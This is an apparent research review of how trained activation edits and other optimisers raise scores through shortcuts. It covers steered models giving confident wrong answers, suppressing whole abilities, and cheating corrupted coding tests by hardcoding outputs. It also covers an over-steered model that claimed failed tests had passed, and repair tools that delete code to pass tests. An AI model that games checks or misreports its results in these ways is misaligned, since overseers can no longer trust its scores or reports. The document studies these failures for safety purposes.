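In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) used majority voting to train activation edits. They added one constant vector at each of the 28 layers of frozen Qwen2.5 models, about 100,000 parameters in all, and trained the vectors for 200 steps with 32 to 64 samples per question. They trained on the test questions, without the answers.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
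|---|---|---|
| Unedited, single answer | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Unedited, majority of several answers | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Vectors trained on majority votes | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Vectors trained on true labels | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| Full fine-tuning on majority votes | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| Full fine-tuning on true labels | 87.9% | 85.1% |

The vectors did no worse when trained without labels than with them, probably because constant vectors cannot memorise separate answers and so gain little from the extra information in true labels. Full fine-tuning can memorise answers, which may explain part of its lead when it trains on the labels of the test questions. The vectors also raised accuracy on 4,500 other maths problems by 23 to 25 points, so they had learned something more general than the votes on particular questions. Some of this gain may again come from format, since the vectors in the later layers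 of Qwen2.5-7B matched tokens such as "solution", "boxed" and "Therefore".

Vakada and colleagues also trained vectors for models that process images or sound, then checked whether the gains came from shortcuts. MathVista, a set of 1,000 visual maths problems, contains 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph. The unedited model got all 49 wrong, mostly by replying that the gap could not be determined. The steered model answered 0 every time and was right once, after falsely claiming that the two people were the same person. Steering replaced an honest refusal with a confident wrong answer in nearly every case, but it raised the benchmark score by one correct answer out of 1,000 questions.

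On MMAU, an audio test, about two thirds of the improvement came from 153 questions that asked how many words contained a stressed or unstressed sound. Accuracy rose by 15.1 points on these questions and by 1.4 points on the other 847, a gain small enough to be chance. The model's reasoning did not support its answers. In one case, it listed three words and then answered "five". Vakada and colleagues think it had learned to give smaller numbers, which happened to match the answer key more often. Majority voting gives no information about the key, so the same habit could just as well have lowered the score.

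The shortcuts stayed narrow in these tests, and a check of all 448 problems in LogicVista, a test of visual reasoning, found no dominant one. Longer training may be riskier. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained model weights on majority votes, and only the maths-specialised models improved. Qwen2.5-3B got better at science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. A model that gives the same answer to every question always matches the majority vote, and a constant vector could in principle produce that behaviour. Vakada and colleagues stopped at 200 steps, too early to rule this out.

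Vakada and colleagues did see training break down with a different kind of edit, which had the same number of parameters but added a vector whose strength depended on the activation being edited. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 71.9% and fell to 61.6% by the last step, with very large differences between runs. On AI2D, a test about diagrams, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 60.3%, well below the unedited model's 73.6%. They blame the lack of any constraint keeping the edited model close to the original. They do not report whether agreement between samples kept rising as accuracy fell, which would distinguish reward hacking from unstable training.

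## Suppressing a whole capability to raise a score

Training with majority voting led one steered model to answer "0" to questions about age gaps that it had previously declined. This could earn reward because wrong answers were not penalised. If a score does penalise wrong answers, an intervention policy can earn reward by making the base model stop answering. Capability suppression raises a score by disabling a whole ability or topic instead of correcting its errors.

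Suppose a base model answers 40 out of 100 questions about medicines correctly. A targeted correction turns some of the 60 wrong answers into right ones and leaves the 40 right ones alone. Suppression removes all 100 answers, and the score rises because the 60 wrong ones are gone. Accidental damage also removes right answers, but without raising the score. FSRL's collapse on school maths was probably accidental, since its preference loss did not reward failure at maths. In principle, an experimenter can tell suppression from accidental damage by restoring the lost ability and keeping the rest of the edit. If the score then falls, removing the ability had raised it.

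### When silence pays

Take a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the model answers a fraction p of a topic's questions correctly, its average score on the topic is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

For the questions about medicines, p is 0.4 and the average score is −0.2 per question. Declining all of them raises that average to 0, a gain of 0.2 per question.

With a penalty of c for a wrong answer, the average becomes p − c(1 − p), and silence pays whenever

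p < c / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Average score at 40% accuracy | Silence pays below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | never |
| 1/3 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.20 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.40 | 75% |

A penalty of 1/3 for each wrong answer gives random guessing among four options the same expected score as declining. With a penalty of 3, a policy can raise the score by suppressing the model's answers on topics where it is right 70% of the time.

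Some scores also give credit for declining to answer. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses c, and declining scores d, then declining scores higher than answering when accuracy is below (c + d) / (1 + c). TruthfulQA's truthfulness score has c = 0 and d = 1, so the threshold is 100% and answering can never score higher than declining, however much the model knows.

The overall score can rise while the model becomes less useful. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c = 1 point, and declining to answer scores 0. A test covers ten equally large topics, and the model is right 80% of the time on nine of them and 40% on the tenth. Its average score is (9 × 0.6 − 0.2) / 10 = 0.52. If the model stops answering questions on the tenth topic, its score rises to 0.54, but the share of questions it answers correctly falls from 76% to 72%.

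Silence is rarely the best edit available. If half of the questions about medicines are easy ones that the model gets right 70% of the time, and half are hard ones that it gets right 10% of the time, declining only the hard half scores 0.2 per question. Improving accuracy from 40% to 65% would score 0.3. But the policy has to tell hard questions from easy ones to decline selectively, and it has to find better answers to improve accuracy. To silence the topic, it only has to recognise it. If a sparse autoencoder has a feature i for medicines, the policy could try to remove the topic with

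h ← h − zᵢdᵢ

This edit has no effect on text where the feature is inactive, because zᵢ is 0 there. Training can therefore find the edit early and converge on it.

Whether silence is a hack depends on what the penalty represents and how people interpret the score. In a system that gives dosage advice, a wrong answer may do more harm than a right one does good, in which case the policy has learned appropriate caution. Silence is a hack if someone chose the −1 penalty for convenience, or if people take the higher score to mean that the model knows more about medicines.

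### Refusals on HarmBench

HarmBench comes closest to testing this incentive with a trained intervention policy. Cho and colleagues gave their policy a reward of 1 when the base model refused a harmful request and 0 when it complied. A policy that made the model refuse every request, harmful or not, would earn the full reward.

| Edit to Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.46 ± 9.05 |
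| Random feature | 45.35 |
| Random feature, limited to a small and growing set | 46.96 |
| Most active feature | 48.03 |
| Learned policy | 49.12 ± 1.59 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs. A deviation of 9.05 gives the unedited average a standard error of 9.05/√3 ≈ 5.2 points, which is more than the gain from random features. The learned policy's gain is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, so neither gain is well established.

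If the gain from random features is real, the HarmBench score may rise even when the model hasn't become better at refusing. Random features lowered accuracy on the ambiguous BBQ items from 60.17% to 58.36%, as one would expect from an arbitrary disturbance. A disturbance might still raise the HarmBench score because a model that loses track of a harmful request no longer complies with it, and a classifier could count the result as a refusal. Cho and colleagues let the model write only 32 tokens per request, so the classifier had little text to judge.

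Stronger edits produced gains too large to dismiss as noise. When one shared policy edited every layer, the score rose from 44.64 to 71.43 in a single run, and separate edits at several layers raised it to 87.14. The policy also used a narrow range of features. Cho and colleagues measured this range by entropy, which was 2.9 for HarmBench, compared with 6.7 for GSM8K. If they used natural logarithms, these values correspond to about 19 and 800 equally common features. If the policy relied on a few features that promote refusal, that would explain both the gains and the narrow range.

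To detect suppression, we need to know whether the same policy also makes the model refuse harmless requests. The reported scores on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated refusals, can't be used to check this because they came from different policies than the HarmBench scores. Gemma's XSTest score rose slightly, from 86.35 to 87.62, but with edits at layer 12, while the HarmBench edits were at layer 21. For Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench rose by 5.36 points with a policy at layer 5, and XSTest fell by 1.90 with a policy at layer 23, so the fall cannot be a side effect of the HarmBench policy.

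The meaning of the XSTest scores is also unclear. Cho and colleagues describe the reward for both benchmarks as 1 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for complying, but they do not explain how they scored harmless requests. They report no test of the HarmBench policy on ordinary questions, so the policy may have taught the model either to recognise harmful requests or just to refuse more.

### Less cheating, or less of everything

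A low rate of bad behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) edited activations to stop the language model Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on programming tasks, and they counted several outcomes separately. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, which corrupts the tests so that a model can pass them only by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. A model can behave honestly by submitting a correct program that fails the corrupted tests. Meek and colleagues also gave the model the original, solvable versions to check that it could still program.

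They compared several kinds of edit at one layer. One was a vector trained by gradient descent to make sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more likely and recorded cheating sentences less likely. Another was a "cap", which limits how far an activation can move along a chosen direction and has no effect below that limit. A third was a "floor", which adds a vector only when the activation has too little of it. The floor's vector points towards reasoning in which the model cites written rules against cheating.

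| Edit | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Neither | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 13% | 75% |
| Trained vector, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 82% |
| Trained vector, strength 20 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 72% |
| Cap on a trained direction | 2% | 75% | 23% | 63% |
| Floor on the rules vector, highest setting | 10% | 58% | 32% | 73% |

Each row covers 60 runs on each version of the tasks. At strength 16, the vector looks like a targeted correction because cheating disappeared, honest submissions rose by 32 points, and the model solved the original tasks at least as often as before.

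The floor shows why the extra columns are necessary. Runs with cheating fell from 16 to 6, but honest submissions went from 36 to 35 and runs with neither outcome rose from 8 to 19. The edit reduced cheating without producing any more honest work. The model still solved 73% of the original tasks, so it had not lost its general ability to program. It may have kept working on the impossible tasks until it ran out of turns.

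In the capped runs, the model solved 38 original tasks instead of 45. This could be a loss of ability, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Meek and colleagues then tried the edits on 309 prompts in ordinary language that invite a model to game a stated grading rule. Another language model judged whether each answer gamed the rule and whether it was degenerate, meaning broken or unusable. In the table below, the "refusal vector" is a version of the trained vector that promotes only sentences rejecting the hack, with no mention of submitting work.

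| Edit | Gamed the rule | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Average difference between cheating and declining, subtracted | 28% | 72% | 1% |
| Vector trained for the programming tasks, strength 20 | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| Refusal vector, strength 24 | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Refusal vector, strength 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |

Raising the refusal vector's strength from 24 to 28 cut the rate of gaming from 12% to 6%. Honest answers rose by only one percentage point, while degenerate answers rose by five. Most of the apparent improvement at this last step therefore came from answers too broken to count as gaming.

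Nobody trained these edits to minimise the gaming rate itself, and Meek and colleagues reported the degenerate answers. Rewarding a policy only for a low gaming rate would favour strength 28 over strength 24, and would not discourage even stronger edits, because a model that produces nothing usable never games a rule.

### A network that stopped answering "7"

*Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* provides the clearest example of agents learning from reward alone to remove an ability, which was the purpose of the experiment. The base model was a small image classifier for handwritten digits. An agent observed one of its weight matrices, changed it and received the reward

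3 × (accuracy on the other nine digits) − 2 × (accuracy on sevens)

One version of the agent multiplied each weight by a factor and the other added a small amount to it.

| Accuracy | Before editing | Multiplying weights | Adding to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevens | 89.55% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| Other digits | 92.84% | 93.51% | 93.50% |

A network that guessed evenly among the ten digits would label 10% of sevens correctly. An accuracy of 0.00% means that the edited network never answered "7" when shown a seven, which suggests that the agent blocked that answer. This is not proof, because a network trained without sevens would also score about zero, having never learned to give that answer.

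The position of the edit is better evidence that the network still held the information needed to recognise sevens. The agent changed only the matrix between a layer of 128 numbers and a layer of 32, so a picture of a seven still produced exactly the same 128 numbers. The original network had recognised sevens from those numbers 89.55% of the time, and restoring the old matrix would let it do so again. Nobody tested whether the 32 numbers after the edited matrix still distinguished sevens from other digits.

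The reward gave the agent an incentive to push accuracy on sevens below chance. With accuracy on the other digits at 93.51%, guessing on sevens would have earned 3 × 0.9351 − 2 × 0.10 ≈ 2.61, while getting every seven wrong earned 2.81. Avoiding the answer "7" may also explain the small improvement on other digits, since the network would no longer mistake a badly written 1 or 9 for a seven.

The agents sometimes did much more damage. In separate tests, they made two edits in a row, and the weight on the other nine digits varied while the penalty for sevens stayed at 2. The table shows results for the agent that added to the weights.

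| Weight on the other digits | Accuracy on the other digits | Accuracy on sevens |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 92.31% | 90.95% |
| 1 | 70.43% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 81.02% | 0.00% |
| 10 | 92.44% | 81.19% |

With a weight of 1, the agent removed the network's ability to recognize sevens but also lost 22 points of accuracy on the other digits. With a weight of 10, it preserved accuracy on the other digits but left the ability to recognize sevens mostly intact. Both results could have been better, because the agent that multiplied weights removed that ability at all three settings and kept at least 91% accuracy on the other digits. The 22-point loss lowered the reward, so it was accidental damage from a poor search. Accuracy on sevens alone would not distinguish the damaged network from the well-edited one.

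An intervention policy can only block an ability, not remove it, because the base model's weights stay frozen. If engineers use one to make a model unlearn dangerous or private knowledge, anyone who can run the base model without the policy can still access that knowledge. This matters a great deal if the model's weights are public, but makes no difference to someone who only wants a chatbot to avoid a topic.

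### Lower bias from a weaker language model

Researchers studying social bias encountered the problem of suppression before anyone trained an intervention policy. StereoSet tests for stereotypes by giving a model two ways to complete a sentence, one stereotypical and one that contradicts the stereotype. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model chooses the stereotypical version, and the ideal is 50%. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) point out in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* that a model that chooses at random gets this ideal score even though it is a bad language model.

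They tested five published methods for reducing bias. One of these, SentenceDebias, edits activations. It compares sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she", finds the main directions in which their representations differ, and subtracts the part of every representation that lies along those directions. These were the results for gender in GPT-2, an early language model:

| Method | Stereotype score | Perplexity | Prefers a meaningful completion |
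|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.65% | 30.2 | 91.01% |
| SentenceDebias | 56.05% | 65.5 | 87.43% |
| Iterative Nullspace Projection | 60.17% | 42.5 | 91.62% |
| Self-Debias | 60.84% | 31.9 | 89.07% |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. SentenceDebias lowered the stereotype score the most but more than doubled the perplexity.

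Random choices explain at most a small part of the drop in bias. The last column shows how often the model prefers a sensible completion to an unrelated one, such as "our housekeeper is computer". SentenceDebias removed about half of the stereotype score's excess over 50%. If it had done this by making half of the model's choices random, the preference for sensible completions would have dropped below 80%, but it dropped only to 87.43%. More likely, the edit removed information about gender, including information that GPT-2 needs to predict ordinary text. For example, predicting "her" after "my sister lost" requires information about gender.

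On a smaller test of religious stereotypes, SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's score from 62.86% to 35.24%, past the ideal of 50%. As with the sevens, a score past chance indicates a push toward the opposite preference, not the absence of one. However, the test has only 105 examples, and Meade and colleagues warn against relying on it.

The trade-off did not appear in every case. In BERT, another early model, SentenceDebias left perplexity almost unchanged, though it also lowered the stereotype score by less than a point. Self-Debias, which lowers the probability of words that the model itself associates with discriminatory text, reduced bias in all the models with little loss of language-modeling ability. After further training on a set of language-understanding tasks, debiased models did about as well on them as the original models, but Meade and colleagues think this training helped the debiased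 models relearn what they had lost. A base model with frozen weights could not relearn in this way.

A reward that includes general performance can prevent much of this damage. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* also trained agents to correct a classifier that associated words such as "black" with toxic comments. The reward combined accuracy on ordinary comments with accuracy on a set designed to reveal the bias. With additive edits, accuracy on the bias set rose from 55.36% to 62.52%, while accuracy on ordinary comments fell from 83.93% to 83.20%. This is much closer to a targeted correction, although accuracy on the bias set is still low for a two-way choice.

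### Avoiding a subject to avoid offence

Detoxification aims to stop language models from writing insults and hate speech, but it can also stop them from writing about whole subjects. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed toxic documents from its training data, discarded toxic outputs as the model produced them, and used PPLM, which steers the model's hidden representations. PPLM trains a small classifier to predict toxicity from these representations, then moves them in a direction that lowers the prediction while keeping the KL divergence from the original output small. It therefore edits activations and has two parts of an intervention policy, a score and a penalty for moving too far.

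An automatic classifier rated 25 continuations of each prompt. The figures are the share of prompts for which it rated at least one continuation as toxic:

| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Discarding toxic outputs | 5% | 31% |
| All three, with the strictest training filter | 1% | 8% |

By this measure, the combined method almost solved the problem for harmless prompts. But Welbl and colleagues found that the models had become worse at predicting text, especially text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also found that detoxification raised perplexity more on African-American English and on text that mentions minority identities than on text in white-aligned English, and that the models became worse at continuing African-American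 English.

This happens because toxicity classifiers learn to treat words such as "gay" as signs of abuse, since abusive comments often mention minorities. They also give African-American English higher toxicity scores on average. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless sentences about a group and 1% of other harmless sentences. A model that stops writing about the group gets fewer flags, and, as in the earlier calculation, the toxicity score doesn't penalize the omission.

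Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, so the improvement was partly real. After strong detoxification, however, they often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still rated as highly toxic, so a growing share of its flags were false alarms. A policy that kept optimising the score from that point would mostly remove acceptable text.

### Cars that stop

An ability can also disappear from physical behaviour. Some of Das and colleagues' camera-avoiding drones stopped short of their goals. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulated traffic and measures it more fully. The system generates the movements of cars and other road users, and an engineer can request driving styles, such as slower or smoother. The speed measure is the negative of how fast an agent moves and turns, so a higher value means slower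 driving.

| Version, when asked for slower driving | Rise in the speed measure | Stalled agents | Speed relative to recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
| Final version | 8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

On the speed measure alone, the early version responded six times as strongly to the request as the final version did, largely by stopping traffic. Stopped traffic is useless for testing how a self-driving car copes with cautious drivers. The final version's figure of 65.1% is only about two points higher than without any request, so it is not alarming. Much of the recorded traffic was presumably parked or waiting.

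Lu and colleagues call the stalling reward hacking. The term describes the misleading speed measure better than it describes the cause of the stalling, because their generator learns to imitate recorded traffic and isn't trained to maximise that measure. The early version had trained for 40,000 steps and the final one for 200,000, so the early version may have stalled because its training was incomplete. A reinforcement-learning agent rewarded by the same measure would have a direct incentive to stall.

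### Repairing a program by deleting it

The most extensive record of optimisers suppressing functions in an existing system comes from automated program repair. A repair program receives faulty software and a set of tests, at least one of which the software fails. It tries many changes until it finds a patch that passes every test. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of three such systems. They called a patch plausible if the patched software gave the right output on all the tests, and correct if the patch removed the defect.

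| System | Defects reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

Two weaknesses in the tests caused the gap between the reported and the correct repairs. Some tests checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, which signals that it finished without an error, so a program that quit immediately with that code would pass. Others checked the output but covered too little of what the software was supposed to do, so a patch could delete the faulty function without failing any of them.

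Across the three older systems, 163 of 181 plausible patches (90%) were equivalent to deleting one piece of code or inserting one command to return or exit early. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) defines such patches as those that delete or skip code, and notes that they can make a full set of tests pass. Some of the deletions removed safety checks and created new security vulnerabilities.

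Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functions. It found correct patches for at least as many defects as each of the other systems, so the more elaborate searches had gained nothing from being able to write more complex changes. Kali's three correct patches also show that deletion is sometimes the right repair. Even an incorrect deletion can help a programmer, because it often points to the faulty lines.

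Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed GenProg's faulty patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced no patches, correct or incorrect. One possible reason is that GenProg could not express the right changes. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. Another possible reason is that the score could not guide the search. Most of the programs failed just one test, so a candidate either passed that test or scored no better than the original.

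An intervention policy that receives a reward of 1 or 0 for a finished answer can get little guidance from training on questions the base model almost never gets right. If the score penalises wrong answers, the policy can raise it immediately by stopping the model from answering those questions, while training may never produce a correct answer to reinforce. Penalising the policy for every correct answer its edits lose would remove the incentive to suppress abilities that still work. It would not help the policy find the missing answers, so the score might not improve at all without suppression.

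## Driving the base model into states it never enters by itself

An intervention policy without limits can set the residual stream to any vector, including vectors that no text produces. The base model's later layers were trained only on vectors that text produces, so how they process any other vector is an accident of training. Some of these accidental behaviors may raise a score, and a policy trained on that score could learn to cause them.

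### What text can reach

A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited input length can read only finitely many prompts, so its unedited activations are isolated points in a continuous space. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that steering almost never produces one of these points. They treat the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's unedited activation as a function of the model's weights. For common architectures, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the function is not zero. A randomly initialised model therefore has probability zero of an exact match, and ordinary training preserves this property.

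They also tested three models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer, trying every token in the vocabulary to find one that reproduced a given activation. This search recovered the whole prompt from unsteered activations, but for steered activations it found no match even for the first token. The closest token was usually the one in the original prompt, even under strong steering.

The theorem concerns exact matches, so it also covers edits too small to change a single word of the model's output. A prompt can still come close enough for practical purposes, as happened with the string that replaced the steering vector for German. An experimenter therefore needs a measure of distance to tell a slightly unusual state from a very unusual one.

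### Measuring how unusual a state is

Ordinary distance is misleading because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance d corrects for this. If unedited activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses this distance to keep edited activations within the typical region. In two dimensions with uncorrelated coordinates, the distance divides each coordinate's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 10 and 1, moving 5 units from the mean gives d = 0.5 along the first coordinate and d = 5 along the second. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) likewise argues that many steering methods wrongly treat changes in all directions as equally harmful.

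The distance also accounts for combinations. Suppose both coordinates have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then

d² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

The point (2, 2) has d ≈ 2.1, but (2, −2) has d ≈ 8.9. Each coordinate is only two standard deviations from its mean at both points, so checking the coordinates separately would not reveal that (2, −2) is abnormal.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that natural activations form an ellipse-shaped cloud in which points at the same distance are equally common (*Genesis Steering*, 2026). Real activations may form a curve instead. If the activations for the seven weekdays lay on a ring, a straight path from Monday to Thursday would cut through the inside, where the Mahalanobis distance is small even though no natural activations lie there. In experiments with weekday arithmetic, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry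 of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that straight-line steering produced unnatural sequences of output probabilities, while following a fitted curve produced natural ones.

A state can also be abnormal because it is too close to the mean. With 1,280 independent, normally distributed coordinates, d² averages 1,280 with a standard deviation of about 51, so nearly all natural states lie in a thin shell far from the mean. *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026) found that guidance pulled activations inward from this shell, so its filter rejects protein sequences that score below 1,229.

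### A unit that only edits switch on

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small network that shows how an unusual state can change an answer. Inputs of class A produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units that output zero whenever their input is negative. The network answers A if the sum of their outputs is positive. The third unit computes

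h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

which is 0, 0, −1 and −2 for the four natural activations, so this unit is always silent.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit outputs 0.5 and the others output zero. The network now answers A, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates. For the other class-B activation, the same edit produces answer A by activating the first unit, which class-A inputs also activate.

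Grant and colleagues call an unusual state "harmless" if its difference from normal states doesn't affect what later layers compute, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway like this one. The effect can also depend on context. In an extended version of the network, the edited activation leads to A when a context value is below 0.75 and to a third class, C, when that value is above 0.75. Without the edit, the context value would have to exceed 1 to produce C. A test that used only low context values would not detect the change.

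### Does optimisation find hidden pathways?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect the unedited models' answers. They then used gradient descent to find a direction in activation space. Copying an activation's component along this direction from one prompt to another was supposed to change the answer, for example from "he" to "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

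When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, 81–100% of the successful edits on this pronoun task got most of their effect from it. The models' own mechanism would have worked nearly as well. When Liu and Chen penalised abnormal activity in GPT-2's later layers, the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the share of successes that relied mainly on a planted pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%. On a grammar task with a stronger natural signal, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 without any penalty, but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

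The distance between edited and natural activations, measured at the point of the edit, did not reveal the hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, successful edits that depended on a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than other successful edits did, perhaps because the pathway let a small edit change the decision. Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

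This is strong evidence that optimisation will use a powerful hidden pathway if there is one, but Liu and Chen built these pathways to be powerful. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits of the usual kinds depended on neurons outside their natural range. But when they barred the search from using the most obvious directions, 49 of 154 successes on the grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B appeared to depend on such activity. Their check would also miss most pathways that use unnatural combinations of normal values, like the point (2, −2), since it caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways of that kind.

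### When a larger dose hides failure

The clearest study of over-steering is Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*. They had Qwen3.6-27B write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and took the average difference in activations as a "task badness" direction. They then steered the model along it during ImpossibleBench's coding tasks with corrupted tests. Strengths are fractions of the length of the residual-stream vector, and a negative strength subtracts the direction. These are the results on a task where the unsteered model nearly always cheated:

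| Strength | Runs with cheating | Replies that pointed out the contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

The last column covers replies to a rejected submission in runs without cheating. At a strength of −0.25, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. On a second task, adding the direction at +0.25 raised cheating from 41% to 87%, and the model gave up on honest fixes sooner.

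At −0.5, the model stopped cheating because it no longer recognized when a test had failed. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly said that a test had passed, even right after the program's output showed a failure. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points on GSM8K and 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro. The model still solved the uncorrupted version of the task in all 20 runs, but that control could not reveal the problem because the model's solutions there did pass.

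Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues set these strengths by hand. A policy rewarded only for avoiding cheating would select −0.5 over −0.25, and its perfect score would not show that the steered model misreads its own test results. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* warns that optimising an imperfect reward can make over-steering worse, since outputs that exploit the scorer may earn a higher reward.

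### Side effects on other skills

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for making two Gemma 2 models express a given concept. It measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, maths, safety and other qualities. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No activation-steering method produced a stronger effect than a good prompt without causing more side effects overall.

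Side effects also grew when Yang and colleagues took edits trained on English data and tested them in the 2B model on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. For plain difference vectors, the gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance to the user's request rose from 0.27 to 0.61, both on scales from 0 to 2. A policy rewarded only for expressing the concept would not be penalized for this loss.

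Other studies report larger losses. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Topical relevance was 44.0 with steering and 78.6 or 82.4 with prompting, depending on the kind of prompt. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence could collapse in ways that knowledge and fluency scores did not predict, so adding such scores to a reward might not prevent the collapse.

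*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that automated safety classifiers can count repeated words or meaningless fragments as successful steering. If such a classifier supplied the reward, a policy could receive as much for an edit that made the output incoherent as for one that changed the model's behaviour.

FSRL's garbled text may have come from extreme feature values, but FSRL did not learn from sampled rewards. There appears to be no documented case of an intervention policy trained with reinforcement learning that raised its score by putting the base model into an abnormal internal state. The closest evidence comes from searches that acted on other systems.

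### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip of rewirable logic cells. The circuit had to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock and could use only a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the cells' connections and functions. Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.

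After 5,000 generations, the final circuit appeared to separate the tones perfectly. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones affected performance. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no connected path to the output. They must have affected their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The equivalent of an activation here is the pattern of voltages inside the chip. The chip's designers intended each logic signal to settle at one of two levels, but during evolution the circuits produced waveforms that made no sense as digital logic. The circuit did what Thompson wanted, so this was not reward hacking. But an earlier version of the score had a loophole, because small measurement effects gave a circuit that only connected its input to its output a score above zero. Evolution got stuck on this useless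 solution until Thompson corrected the score.

The evolved radio that Skalse and colleagues mention is closer to reward hacking. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that the score also had to reward the strength of the output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators.

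Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They appear to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs. The circuit's voltages, again the equivalent of activations, carried a signal from outside. Even some of the working oscillators depended on their surroundings and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

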